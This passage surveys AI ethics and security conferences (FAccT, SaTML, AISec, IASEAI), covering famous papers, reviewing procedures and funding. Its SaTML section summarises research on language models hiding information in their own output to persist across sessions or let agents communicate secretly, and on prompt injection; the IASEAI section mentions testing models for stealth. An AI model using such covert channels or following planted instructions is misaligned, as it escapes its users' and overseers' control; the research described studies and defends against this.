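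### Two papers that travelled far

FAccT has published at least two papers known far outside the conference. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries and ran them through commercial software that guesses a person's gender. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of women with darker skin, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

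The companies responded by improving their products, as speakers at the first FAT* had already reported. IBM, one of the companies whose software "Gender Shades" had tested, left the facial recognition business in 2020. The AI Index lists that decision among the five AI ethics topics that received the most news coverage that year. IBM made the decision during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it can't be credited to the paper alone.

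*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues, warned that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use a lot of energy and pick up prejudices from huge collections of unchecked web text. It also warned that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Gebru, one of the leaders of Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute with the company over the paper, though Google maintained that she had resigned.

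The AI Index put her dismissal on the same list of five news topics. FAccT held its 2021 meeting the following March, so the paper was already famous before anyone presented it there. It became widely known much more because of Google than because of the conference.

*Gender Shades* may have depended more on FAT*. It tested other people's products and proposed no new algorithm, which many reviewers at a machine learning conference in 2018 would have counted against it. If so, the new conference mattered because it accepted the paper, and the paper's later influence came through the press and the companies.

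Neither paper is typical. *Gender Shades* used an original dataset, but only about 10% of FAccT's papers in the first four years did. Many others reused a few public datasets, such as records of American incomes or German loan applications. Both papers also criticised well-known companies and made a point that a newspaper could explain in a sentence. Gebru co-wrote both, so some of their success may be due to her. They show that a paper at a small conference can have influence well beyond it. The only general evidence on the practical impact of the other 222 papers from the first four years is the survey, in which most respondents thought there had been less impact than there should have been.

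### The argument over fairness mathematics

The best-known criticism from inside FAccT is that its authors reduce fairness to equations. Hardt, Price and Srebro's "equality of opportunity" is a good example of what the critics mean. Let A be the group an applicant belongs to, let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay a loan, and let Ŷ = 1 if the lender's software approves it. The software satisfies the definition if

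P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

Under this definition, people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they are in. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 80 in the first group would repay but only 40 in the second. Software that approves three quarters of those who would repay in each group will approve 60 of them in the first and 30 in the second. This meets the definition, but the definition doesn't take into account why half as many people in the second group would repay, or whether past discrimination contributed.

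In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) examined how common this kind of abstraction was in 526 papers from FAccT and AIES between 2018 and 2021. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. They called a paper "concrete" if it discussed ethical questions through an existing technology, particular groups of people or a specific social setting, and "abstract" if it relied on general principles, thought experiments or mathematics. They also recorded how seriously each paper dealt with AI's unequal effects on different groups. Two people separately judged 91% of the papers and almost always agreed.

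| | FAccT | AIES |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete papers | 58% | 48% |
| Papers that did not mention unequal effects | 25% | 50% |

FAccT did better than AIES on both measures, but it didn't improve much. Its share of concrete papers was 56% in 2018 and 54% in 2021. Most of the progress was at AIES, which started much lower.

Birhane and colleagues also looked at how authors had used COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation that found the program biased against Black defendants, and released the data. Many FAccT and AIES authors used the data to work on making such predictions fairer. Few of them asked how the police had come to arrest these people, or whether better predictions would do the defendants any good.

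This is a strong point about COMPAS, but the classification is more debatable as a general standard. A theorem about fairness is abstract by definition, but it can help someone choose between two lending systems. The ratings also depend on political judgements. Rodolfa and colleagues worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office to predict who was likely to be arrested again, so that social services could prepare to help them. Birhane and colleagues still marked their paper "inadequate", objecting that the researchers hadn't sufficiently questioned the justice system they were working in.

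Some researchers want to improve existing institutions, and others think this props up institutions that ought to change completely. Respondents to Laufer and colleagues' survey described the same split. One asked whether FAccT wanted to be a community that "does stuff" or one that "complains about stuff".

The programme has since moved somewhat toward the critics' concerns. In 2026 the two focus areas closest to those concerns, "experiences and interactions" and "power and practice", made up 118 of the 325 papers, while only 32 papers were mainly about developing and deploying systems. Authors choose these labels themselves, and a label doesn't show how well a paper treats the people it is about.

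### Company influence

The 2022 meeting in Seoul was unusually self-critical. Laufer and colleagues, Birhane and colleagues, and Young and colleagues presented their papers there. Microsoft sponsored the meeting and had 17 papers in the programme. It also listed nine steering committee members among its contributions to the conference, including Barocas and Wallach, who had both helped run FAT/ML.

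Young and colleagues regarded Google's treatment of Gebru as an example of outright censorship, but they were also concerned about less direct corporate influence. They drew on research about medicine, where trials paid for by drug companies tend to favour the companies' products. Such trials can be rigorous and still be biased, because the bias comes from choices about which questions to ask and which results to publish. A reader can't find it by checking each paper for errors. Tobacco companies did something similar when they funded honest research into heredity and cancer, which drew attention away from smoking.

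If this happens at FAccT, it would show up as missing papers. One of Laufer and colleagues' respondents similarly said that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". Other respondents thought the conference should find a way to let companies contribute, since many good researchers work for them. Company researchers can also get a finding into a product, which outsiders seldom can. *Gender Shades* is a partial counterexample, because it changed products from the outside.

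The obvious test would be to compare company-funded papers with independent ones on the same subject, as medical researchers have done. That requires authors to disclose who paid them. In 2021 a group of FAccT members complained that the conference didn't require this disclosure. The reforms that followed were mostly about organisers and sponsors. Besides the limit on how much one sponsor should give, the by-laws that FAccT (2023) adopted extended disclosure to the steering committee.

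Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) report in *Taking Stock at FAccT* that the members remain divided. At the 2025 meeting in Athens, they asked a small group to complete sentences such as "FAccT should…", which produced 33 statements. They put these on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add new ones but can't reply to each other. By the start of August, 128 people had cast 4,531 votes.

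There was no consensus on how much company money or involvement was appropriate, but 72% opposed a proposal to cut sponsorship to a minimum by ending financial support for attendees, and 3% favoured it. Refusing sponsors' money is awkward because it helps people attend who otherwise couldn't afford to.

### Whose perspectives are missing

The voters agreed more readily that FAccT leans toward the United States and the West. Practical remedies were popular too. Local meetings for people who can't get a visa had 71% support and no opposition, and 68% of voters wanted prices to vary by country. The 2026 chairs issued decisions by mid-April to give authors time to apply for visas, but they regretted that this helped to compress the reviewing.

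These votes have the same weakness as the 2022 survey. The 128 participants were about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel, coincidentally the same percentage as in the survey. All of them had heard about the vote through FAccT's own channels, so people the conference has never reached had no say in how it should reach them. Only nine participants came back later to vote on newer statements.

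Politics is another gap. Of the 54 people who told Laufer and colleagues their political views, two thirds called themselves liberal, and the next most common answer was socialist. None chose conservative or libertarian. The sample is too small to prove that FAccT has no conservatives, but it probably doesn't have many. This matters because FAccT hopes to influence regulation, and conservative governments regulate AI too.

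The geographical gap may be growing. In 2025 researchers in China contributed to 812 responsible AI papers at the six conferences that Stanford HAI tracks, more than twice as many as researchers in the United States did. FAccT published 147 such papers in total, so a researcher who follows the subject only through FAccT will miss at least 665 of the papers from China.

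## IEEE SaTML: a conference for machine learning security

FAccT's founders wanted to bring computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists. The founders of SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, had a narrower gap to close, between two groups of computer scientists. Researchers in machine learning security study how an attacker could make a model misbehave or get private information out of it, and how to prevent this. Until SaTML first met in 2023, they published mostly at other people's conferences. Some of their papers went to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and others to security conferences such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. (IEEE is a large professional society for engineers.)

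A security reviewer usually asks who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and whether anyone would bother with the attack, while a machine learning reviewer is more likely to ask how a defence scores on standard tests or whether its mathematical guarantee holds. A paper could easily satisfy one reviewer and disappoint the other, and readers in either field could miss work published in the other's proceedings.

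Nicolas Papernot, one of SaTML's two founding chairs, worked in both groups. According to *Keynote Announcement* (2023), he was an associate chair of the IEEE symposium and an area chair of NeurIPS, and his work on privacy had won awards at ICLR in 2017 and 2022. So a lack of recognition from machine learning reviewers was not his reason for starting a new conference.

### The workshop of April 2020

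Papernot had already tried to bring the two groups together at a workshop, *Towards Trustworthy ML*, held online as part of ICLR on 26 April 2020. Papernot, then at Google Brain, chaired it with Florian Tramèr of Stanford and gave the opening remarks. The other organisers were Carmela Troncoso, Nicholas Carlini and Shibani Santurkar.

The organisers complained that much of the field's work dealt with tidy mathematical problems that had little to do with real threats. Their main example was the standard way of testing whether an image classifier is robust. Researchers take an image x and let the attacker add any change δ that is small enough:

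‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the limit on the size of the change, and p sets how to measure that size. If p is infinity, for example, no pixel may change by more than ε. The classifier is robust at x if it gives the same answer for every allowed x + δ. This definition is convenient because a defence can come with a proof that covers every allowed change. But someone trying to get malicious software past a filter can ignore ε and change as much of the program as they like, as long as it still works. The organisers called the standard version a "toy" problem, though one that researchers still hadn't solved, and asked for work on real systems such as malware detectors and voice assistants.

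The organisers also wanted researchers to reconsider who the attacker is. Work on fairness usually assumes that a model's owner wants to make it fairer, but some owners have no incentive to. They invited papers on making a system fairer from outside, with its owner treated as the adversary. They also suggested that people could use attack techniques to protect themselves from invasive software. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, was one of the four invited speakers.

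The event was small and informal. Thirteen days after the deadline, the organisers accepted sixteen papers of up to four pages. They published no proceedings. The Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, paid for a best paper award.

### Whether SaTML grew out of the workshop

The two events shared organisers and speakers. Papernot chaired both, and Troncoso co-chaired the 2024 SaTML with him. Gebru and Zico Kolter were invited speakers at the workshop and gave talks at the first SaTML. The events also had similar aims. The ICLR organisers wanted to strengthen "cross-community collaborations", and in the call for the first SaTML, in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) promised that the conference would help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community".

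However, the call doesn't mention the workshop or any other earlier event. Papernot came closest to explaining SaTML's origins at its second meeting. Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, reports that he was pleased that a community he and others had begun to build "at workshops and machine learning and security conferences" had found a home. He spoke of workshops in the plural, and Wyllie probably reported him accurately, since she was one of his students.

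ICML's *Workshop on the Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* was meant to bring together the same communities in 2019. In 2018, Papernot had presented an overview of the field at AISec, a workshop attached to a security conference. Patrick McDaniel, SaTML's other founding chair, was neither an organiser nor a reviewer of the 2020 workshop, but he had supervised Papernot's doctorate at Pennsylvania State University.

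The ICLR workshop was therefore one of several meetings where SaTML's community formed. It shared people and aims with the conference, but there is no sign that it became SaTML the way FAT/ML became FAT*.

### Four meetings

Papernot sent out the call on 20 May 2022, and the first meeting opened in Raleigh, North Carolina, less than nine months later. The dates and places below for the first three meetings come from dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*.

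| Dates | Place | Papers | Pages of proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 February 2023 | Raleigh | 40 | 704 |
| 9–11 April 2024 | Toronto | 34 | – |
| 9–11 April 2025 | Copenhagen | perhaps 60 | 1,026 |
| 23–25 March 2026 | Munich | perhaps 60 | – |

The last two paper counts are estimates. For Copenhagen, the only figure available is the length of the printed proceedings, *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)* (2025). If the papers were as long as those of 2023, there were about 58. For Munich, SaTML's *Program* lists 21 papers on the first of the three days, which would make about 60 in total if the other days were as full. The organisers numbered the posters from 1 to 123, but it isn't clear whether they were counting posters or using submission numbers.

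SaTML doesn't seem to publish submission or attendance figures, so its acceptance rate can't be compared with FAccT's. It is a small conference even by the highest estimate. FAccT accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025, and ICML accepted about a hundred times as many in 2026. The home page for the Munich meeting listed no date or place for 2027.

The best description of who came to the first meeting is *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023), a post by the research team at Arthur, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI. The team met many people from industry, including some from Nvidia and Intuit, and thought the conference had "a more practical feel without being dominated by Big Tech companies". The team was presenting a paper there, so it was hardly neutral, and it gave an impression of who attended rather than a count.

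At that meeting Kolter looked back on five years of research into attacks. Some people had told him that the field should stop worrying about worst cases and define robustness as coping with ordinary changes in data. He replied with a well-known picture of a pig, which a classifier labels an airplane after an attacker has altered the image. He argued that if a program can't do something as basic as recognizing the pig, researchers should make sure that it can. In her keynote, Gebru questioned whether people should build some of these technologies at all, and opposed attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks).

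The topics in SaTML's first call for papers included "fairness", "accountability" and "transparency", the three words in FAccT's name. By 2025 the organisers had dropped the last two and merged fairness with interpretability. They still invite people from FAccT's community. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic audits, gave a keynote in Toronto, and Moritz Hardt, who co-founded FAT/ML, gave one of the four in Munich.

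### How SaTML reviews a paper

The organisers explained their procedure in the call for the Copenhagen meeting, SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The calendar for Munich, in SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, has the same stages:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Submission deadline | 24 September 2025 |
| Early rejection | 29 October 2025 |
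| Discussion and revision | 19 November to 3 December 2025 |
| Decision | 10 December 2025 |

Authors submit an anonymous paper, and the chairs first assign it only two reviewers. If the chairs conclude from the two reviews that the paper has no chance, they reject it at once. Otherwise they assign more reviewers. The first year's call had no such stage, and the organisers say they use it to reduce the load on reviewers. Suppose 100 papers come in and each would normally get four reviews. If the chairs reject 40 of them after two, the committee writes 320 reviews instead of 400. Authors rejected at this stage hear six weeks sooner and can submit elsewhere, but they cannot answer the reviews because the discussion hasn't started yet.

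The remaining authors then have two weeks to exchange anonymous messages with their reviewers. They can correct mistakes in the reviews and answer questions. They can also revise the paper, which ICLR allows but NeurIPS does not, and add new results if these settle an open question.

Decisions follow a week later, eleven weeks after the deadline. The chairs may accept a paper outright or ask for small changes, which a "shepherd" from the committee checks. They invite a limited number of authors to make a major revision. These authors receive a written summary of what the reviewers expect, and the same reviewers judge the new version. FAccT adopted a similar step in 2026, but used it for 304 papers.

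SaTML has a less common rule that authors resubmitting a paper rejected by another conference must attach the most recent reviews, unedited except to keep them anonymous, and explain how they have responded. If they try to hide the rejection, for instance by changing the title, the chairs may reject the paper without further consideration. The organisers evidently expect some submissions to have been rejected elsewhere, which is a common worry about dedicated venues. The rule lets reviewers check whether a paper has improved, but it also means that an unfair review from the previous conference could influence them.

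SaTML is archival and, unlike FAccT, has no option to publish only an abstract. Its authors are nearly all computer scientists, for whom a conference paper counts on a CV. Like the large conferences, it bans double submission but allows preprints. Authors may also warn a company about a weakness in its product while the paper is under review, so the company has time to fix it.

The ban matters more because ICLR also reviews papers between mid-September and early December. An author with a finished paper in September can't submit to ICLR first and fall back on SaTML that winter, so the two conferences compete for the same papers.

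### Three kinds of paper

SaTML accepts research papers, systematizations of knowledge and position papers. A research paper can have up to twelve pages of main text and must contain new work, evidence or ideas.

A systematization of knowledge, or SoK, organises existing research. It may clarify a large area, propose a new way of classifying it, or test a long-held belief. Like research papers, SoKs can have up to twelve pages, and their titles begin with "SoK:". In Munich, Staab and colleagues presented one on data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. They argued that privacy and security researchers had often worked on parts of this problem without recognising the connection, and they put this work into a single framework. Papers like this are especially useful in a field whose members come from different communities, since two groups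 may have different names for the same thing.

Position papers argue for a view in five to twelve pages. Kuo, Yadav and Smith wrote one for the Munich conference about federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. They interviewed users, software providers and researchers, and found obstacles that were mostly missing from the research literature, such as a lack of trust between the organisations.

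The organisers of the 2020 workshop had complained about this kind of gap between research and practice, and it is a recurring subject at SaTML. A paper in Raleigh by Apruzzese and colleagues was titled *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, referring to the calculations behind many attacks in the research literature. In Munich, Frankart and colleagues criticised tests of fraud detection in which the attacker can freely alter the numbers that describe a transaction. A real fraudster has to make transactions that produce those numbers, which costs money. At the same meeting, Rabieinejad Balagafsheh and colleagues reported on interviews and a day of discussion with 20 heads of security at Canadian organisations. Like the interview studies at FAccT, their study would probably have been harder to get accepted at a machine learning conference.

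### How much of it is alignment

Security researchers worry about people who attack a system, while alignment researchers worry about the system's own aims, even if nobody attacks it. SaTML's calls for papers for 2023, 2025 and 2026 mention "safe" machine learning, but none lists alignment as a topic.

The accepted papers fit this description. dblp's *SaTML 2023* (2023) lists all 40 from the first meeting. Judging by their titles, roughly ten mainly concerned privacy and roughly eight concerned fairness or the effects of automated decisions on people. Most of the others dealt with attacks, defences and ways to prove that a model is robust. The paper closest to alignment was a survey by Räuker, Ho and colleagues of methods for interpreting the inner workings of neural networks. Alignment researchers use such methods to look for unwanted goals inside a model, though the methods also have many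 other uses.

In another paper, *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Arthur's team criticise technical definitions of human values that ignore the setting in which people use a system. Despite its title, the paper is much closer to the debates at FAccT than to alignment research. Alignment did come up in a talk by Jacob Steinhardt, who discussed how training models to match our idea of human behaviour can go wrong.

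The first day in Munich was similar. Of its 21 papers, the closest to AI safety was a position paper by Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi of Microsoft. They argued that, contrary to the usual assumption, a language model can carry information between sessions without a separate memory, by hiding it in its own output and recovering it when someone feeds that output back in. In their demonstration, a person plants the hidden behaviour, which is an ordinary security problem. They also raised two alignment questions: whether models might start doing this by themselves under future training, a possibility they called more speculative than the planted case, and whether AI agents could use it to communicate in secret.

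That makes about one paper in 40 in 2023, and one in 21 on a single day in 2026. Titles and abstracts are a crude guide, and a stricter reader might count none. Either way, someone looking to publish alignment research would find few others working on it at SaTML.

The answer changes if AI safety includes keeping systems under their users' control. Several papers in Munich were about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page. An assistant that follows instructions planted by an attacker is not under its user's control, whatever its aims are. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a filter to remove such instructions before they reach the model. The Toronto conference also had a session on forensic analysis, which tries to establish why a model produced a particular output, including when it failed. This would be just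 as useful after an alignment failure as after an attack.

### AISec, a workshop that stayed attached

The field also has a much older venue, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec), which has remained a workshop of the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). AISec held its 18th edition alongside CCS in Taipei on 17 October 2025. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018), an overview of the field, appeared at the 11th edition. If AISec has met every year, it began in 2008, six years before FAT/ML.

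Most workshops are non-archival, but AISec's papers appear in formal proceedings (ACM, 2025), so researchers get a publication they can list without anyone having to found a conference. AISec accepts research, position and SoK papers, as does SaTML, whose founders may well have taken these categories from the security field.

In 2025 AISec accepted 24 papers, only ten fewer than SaTML had in 2024. The main difference is how much time each paper gets. AISec lasts one day, with three keynotes and two poster sessions, and only four of the 24 papers got a short talk. Authors received their reviews and the decision together, less than six weeks after the deadline, so they could not reply or revise first. SaTML takes about twice as long to review papers and had nine sessions of talks in Toronto.

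AISec and SaTML also differ in scope. AISec covers attacks on AI and the use of AI to catch spam, phishing and intruders, which suits the security researchers who are already at CCS. It is less suited to bringing security and machine learning researchers together, since the latter would have to travel to a security conference to attend. SaTML belongs to neither field, but researchers from both have to make a special trip. Without attendance figures by field, it is unclear whether SaTML mixes the two communities better.

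Competition from SaTML doesn't seem to have hurt AISec. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) lists Konrad Rieck as one of the Munich meeting's two programme chairs, and he also reviewed for AISec in 2025. Yizhu Wang, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner of Berkeley had a paper on defending against prompt injection at AISec that October and another at SaTML five months later.

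## IASEAI: a conference for researchers and policymakers together

SaTML's organisers wanted to reach other computer scientists, while the founders of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI, pronounced "eye-see-eye") wanted to reach governments as well. They held their first conference three months after setting up the association. The conference has met twice, both times in Paris, and its first volume of proceedings came out in July 2026.

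### Why the founders formed an association

In November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where countries including the United States and China agreed to work together on the risks of advanced AI. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that has since become an IASEAI affiliate, progress toward cooperation then stalled. In May 2024 a steering committee under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began work on "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". The committee registered IASEAI as a nonprofit in November 2024.

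The founders' complaint in this account was about governments, and the account doesn't mention machine learning conferences or reviewers who undervalued safety research. A NeurIPS workshop for machine learning researchers would have done little to address that complaint. Workshop organisers can't easily speak for anyone after the workshop, but an association can enrol members, accept grants and issue statements all year. It can also choose the city and week of its conference to fit a diplomatic summit.

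IASEAI now has more than 2,000 members and affiliates such as Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. A council develops its policies in four areas: community, research, policy and education.

The founders recruited from both AI safety and AI ethics. *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, an undated list from doc.surf, shows a steering committee that includes Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who warn that advanced AI could escape human control, and Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental harms. The committee also includes Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, two people from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and employees of Microsoft and IBM. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the history of fairness testing that FAccT authors often cite, sits on the council.

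IASEAI's stated mission is to "ensure that AI systems are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Developers mostly test a model on many examples, which can't rule out a failure on the next one, so a guarantee would need something closer to a proof. CDAC Network describes a two-part strategy of research on "provably safe" systems and a push for enforceable rules that go beyond what companies impose on themselves.

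Much of the money has come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) announced $1.85 million for general support in February 2025, days before the first conference. A second notice with the same title (2026) announced another $1.95 million in July 2026. Neither gives IASEAI's total budget, so it is unclear whether IASEAI would meet FAccT's target of taking no more than 20% of sponsorship from one source. Tegmark, the institute's president, also sits on IASEAI's steering committee.

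The people running IASEAI day to day are also closely connected. Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim executive director, is also executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, according to his profile on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

### The first conference, February 2025

IASEAI '25 took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drew up an early set of international AI principles. The Paris AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, opened three days later.

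Admission was free but by invitation only. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, applicants had to send either a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. The organisers could therefore choose their audience as well as their speakers. This probably helped them bring officials, campaigners and researchers together, but it also let them exclude people.

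CDAC Network says the conference "drew thousands of participants". That presumably includes people who watched online, since ICT4Peace, another participant, links to recordings of a livestream.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* lists over 40 talks at the conference. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, spoke by video about whether language models understand what they write. He thinks they understand it much as people do, and that scientists who can't agree on this are likely to misjudge what the systems can do.

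Some of the talks would have fitted into NeurIPS. Evi Micha spoke about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually turn people's comparisons of answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the model assumes that

P(a person prefers a to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, a person would choose the first answer 73% of the time. The developers look for the scores that best fit everyone's choices. Micha treated this as a kind of election, because the developers have to combine different people's preferences into one ranking. She showed that the usual method breaks basic principles of voting theory, such as the rule that if everyone prefers a to b, the final ranking should put a above b. She also proposed methods that do better.

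NeurIPS had published this work two months earlier. It had also published the simulation that Zhijing Jin presented, in which most AI agents failed to share a resource sustainably. Esben Kran's talk was about DarkBench, which tests chatbots for manipulative habits such as flattery. ICLR had just accepted the paper. These researchers already had their formal publications, and IASEAI let them explain the results to people who don't go to machine learning conferences.

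### Where safety and ethics researchers agreed

FAccT's strategic plan excludes work on purely hypothetical problems, which rules out many of the risks that Russell and Bengio worry about. The IASEAI '25 programme covered both such risks and present-day harms. An attendee's account, SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), describes talks and posters on catastrophic risk as well as on misinformation, data rights, the psychological effects of generative AI on marginalised people, and Islamic ethics of care.

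Speakers from the two camps nearly agreed on at least one question. Bengio and Tegmark argued that companies should build limited systems that serve as tools instead of pursuing artificial general intelligence. Mitchell said that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. Her work in AI ethics starts from different concerns, but a government that followed her advice would restrict many of the same products.

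Researchers and policymakers had less to say to each other about how to align AI with human values. Giada Pistilli and her colleagues at the company Hugging Face presented a poster on a dataset they had built to examine the cultural values in language models' answers. They asked whose values a model should follow when societies disagree. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, concluded that "getting alignment is essentially impossible." He compared AI systems to companies, which also pursue aims that may differ from society's, and said that regulation would always be imperfect.

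### The call to action

On the last day IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. The points included binding safety standards, more publicly funded research, and measures to stop AI from disrupting institutions and society. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that the organisers based them on the research and discussions at the conference. Russell said the world had to act so that highly capable AI would not be "the last event in human history".

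The summit went badly for anyone who wanted binding rules. The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration, and US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "strangle" AI. A statement published three days beforehand probably came too late to change a text that diplomats were already negotiating, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether IASEAI can influence governments over a longer period.

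The most pointed criticism came from a sympathetic attendee, a representative of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI regulation. The representative also seems to have attended the discussions around the summit. In the Center's *IASEAI '25* (2025), the representative wrote that the conference had mainly gathered people "already committed to AI safety", and that the debate had to include those who doubt the need for regulation for economic, military or ideological reasons.

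The invitation system may have made this worse, since someone who thinks AI safety is overblown is unlikely to write a statement of interest in it. But the attendees' views varied. Erica Finkel of Meta spoke about the unpredictable behaviour of AI agents, and Zico Kolter, who had also spoken at the first SaTML, objected to simple comparisons between AI and purely destructive technologies. The people missing were mostly opponents of regulation, like the politicians who prevailed at the summit.

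### The second conference, February 2026

The association returned to Paris a year later and met at the headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended over three days. The article praises the meeting as "the most honest three days in AI this year", so its figures may well come from the organisers. If they are right, IASEAI '26 was larger than FAccT 2025, which had about 630 attendees.

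The main conference seems to have lasted two of the three days. Maastricht University's *Second annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a record of one attendee's visit, gives the dates as 24 and 25 February. A workshop on AI, manipulation and information integrity followed on the 26th. FAccT began as a workshop at another conference, while IASEAI was hosting its own workshops by its second year.

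The timing was less useful than in 2025. The next summit in the series, in New Delhi, ended a few days before IASEAI '26 began, so researchers in Paris could respond to what governments had decided but couldn't send them recommendations beforehand. Any conference that plans its agenda around summits risks this problem, because summit dates and locations change and a conference has to book its rooms long in advance.

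On one panel, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, Nathan Walker presented an index of AI and human rights, and April Yoder presented one on AI and democratic values. Yoder works for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose founder, Marc Rotenberg, was also on the panel. Another speaker came from WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights. Rutgers calls all of these "research presentations", although some of the speakers work for organisations that campaign on the same subjects.

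### How IASEAI became a publisher

For 2026, IASEAI asked for full papers and arranged for AAAI Press to publish the accepted ones. AAAI Press may have been an obvious partner because it also publishes AIES and because three members of IASEAI's steering committee (Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman and Francesca Rossi) are former presidents of AAAI.

Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers didn't know each other's names. Papers could be up to ten pages long, plus references and optional appendices. IASEAI's paper template closely follows the one for NeurIPS, down to a sample table about the parts of a neuron, so a researcher with a NeurIPS draft would have had little to reformat. Authors could post a preprint as long as they didn't name the conference. There seems to be no public acceptance rate, so it's hard to compare IASEAI's standards with those of the other conferences.

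The proceedings are archival, because AAAI Press required authors to sign over their copyright and registered a permanent identifier for each paper. Micha could present work at IASEAI '25 that NeurIPS had already published, but papers in the 2026 proceedings can't now be submitted to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The publisher's instructions don't include an option to print only an abstract, which FAccT has offered since 2018.

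Someone who wanted to keep a paper eligible for another conference could still apply to a workshop. AIMII, the workshop on manipulation, invited abstracts for posters and short talks by 10 January 2026 and promised decisions a week later. A week's turnaround suits work in progress but leaves little time for careful review.

AAAI Press left appendices out of the proceedings and suggested that authors post a longer version elsewhere. This matters little for a legal paper, but machine learning authors often put proofs and extra experiments in an appendix, so a reader who has only the published version may be unable to check the result.

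### What is in the proceedings

The papers came out on 15 July 2026, about twenty weeks after the meeting. The website of the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference lists 58 items, probably nearly all of them papers. In the volume, which is alphabetical by first author, all 25 items from Li to Scher are papers and average 14 pages. The 368 pages before them have room for about 26 more at that length. FAT* published 17 papers from its first meeting and SaTML published 40.

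Papers taken from one part of an alphabetical list also make a fair sample of subjects, since surnames have little to do with what people study. The table groups the 25 papers by subject, based on their titles, and some could go in more than one row.

| Main subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law, policy and institutions | 10 | A review of 775 data centres outside the US |
| Building or testing safer systems | 9 | How fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards |
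| Fairness, health and people's wishes | 5 | Which tasks people want robots to do for them |
| AI safety and ethics as fields | 1 | Roytburg and Miller's study of the split between them |

Law and policy are a much larger part of IASEAI than of FAccT, where they were the main focus of 9% of papers in 2026. The first row of the table is broader than FAccT's category, but even by a strict count, five papers in 25 (20%) are about law and policy. These five cover companies' safety policies, the EU's AI Act, national control of computing power, American public opinion on AI governance, and an international agreement on superintelligence.

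Several papers would have been hard to place at FAccT because they deal with dangers from future systems. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote about testing models for stealth and awareness of their own situation, both of which a model would need to deceive its developers. Oh and colleagues proved that a system can still learn the best behaviour when a safety filter overrides its dangerous choices. This result is close to the guaranteed safety in IASEAI's mission statement. By contrast, another paper presents a model that predicts foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario, which a medical journal might have published.

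At least five of the 25 papers have an author who has also published at NeurIPS or ICLR: Li Fei-Fei, Zhijing Jin, Chris Russell, Maarten Sap and Rohin Shah. Checking every author would certainly turn up more. On four of these papers, that person is listed last, the usual place for whoever supervised the work. So established machine learning groups send papers to IASEAI, though perhaps not the ones they think NeurIPS would accept. It is much too early to tell from citations whether their colleagues read them there.

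### Advocacy and peer review

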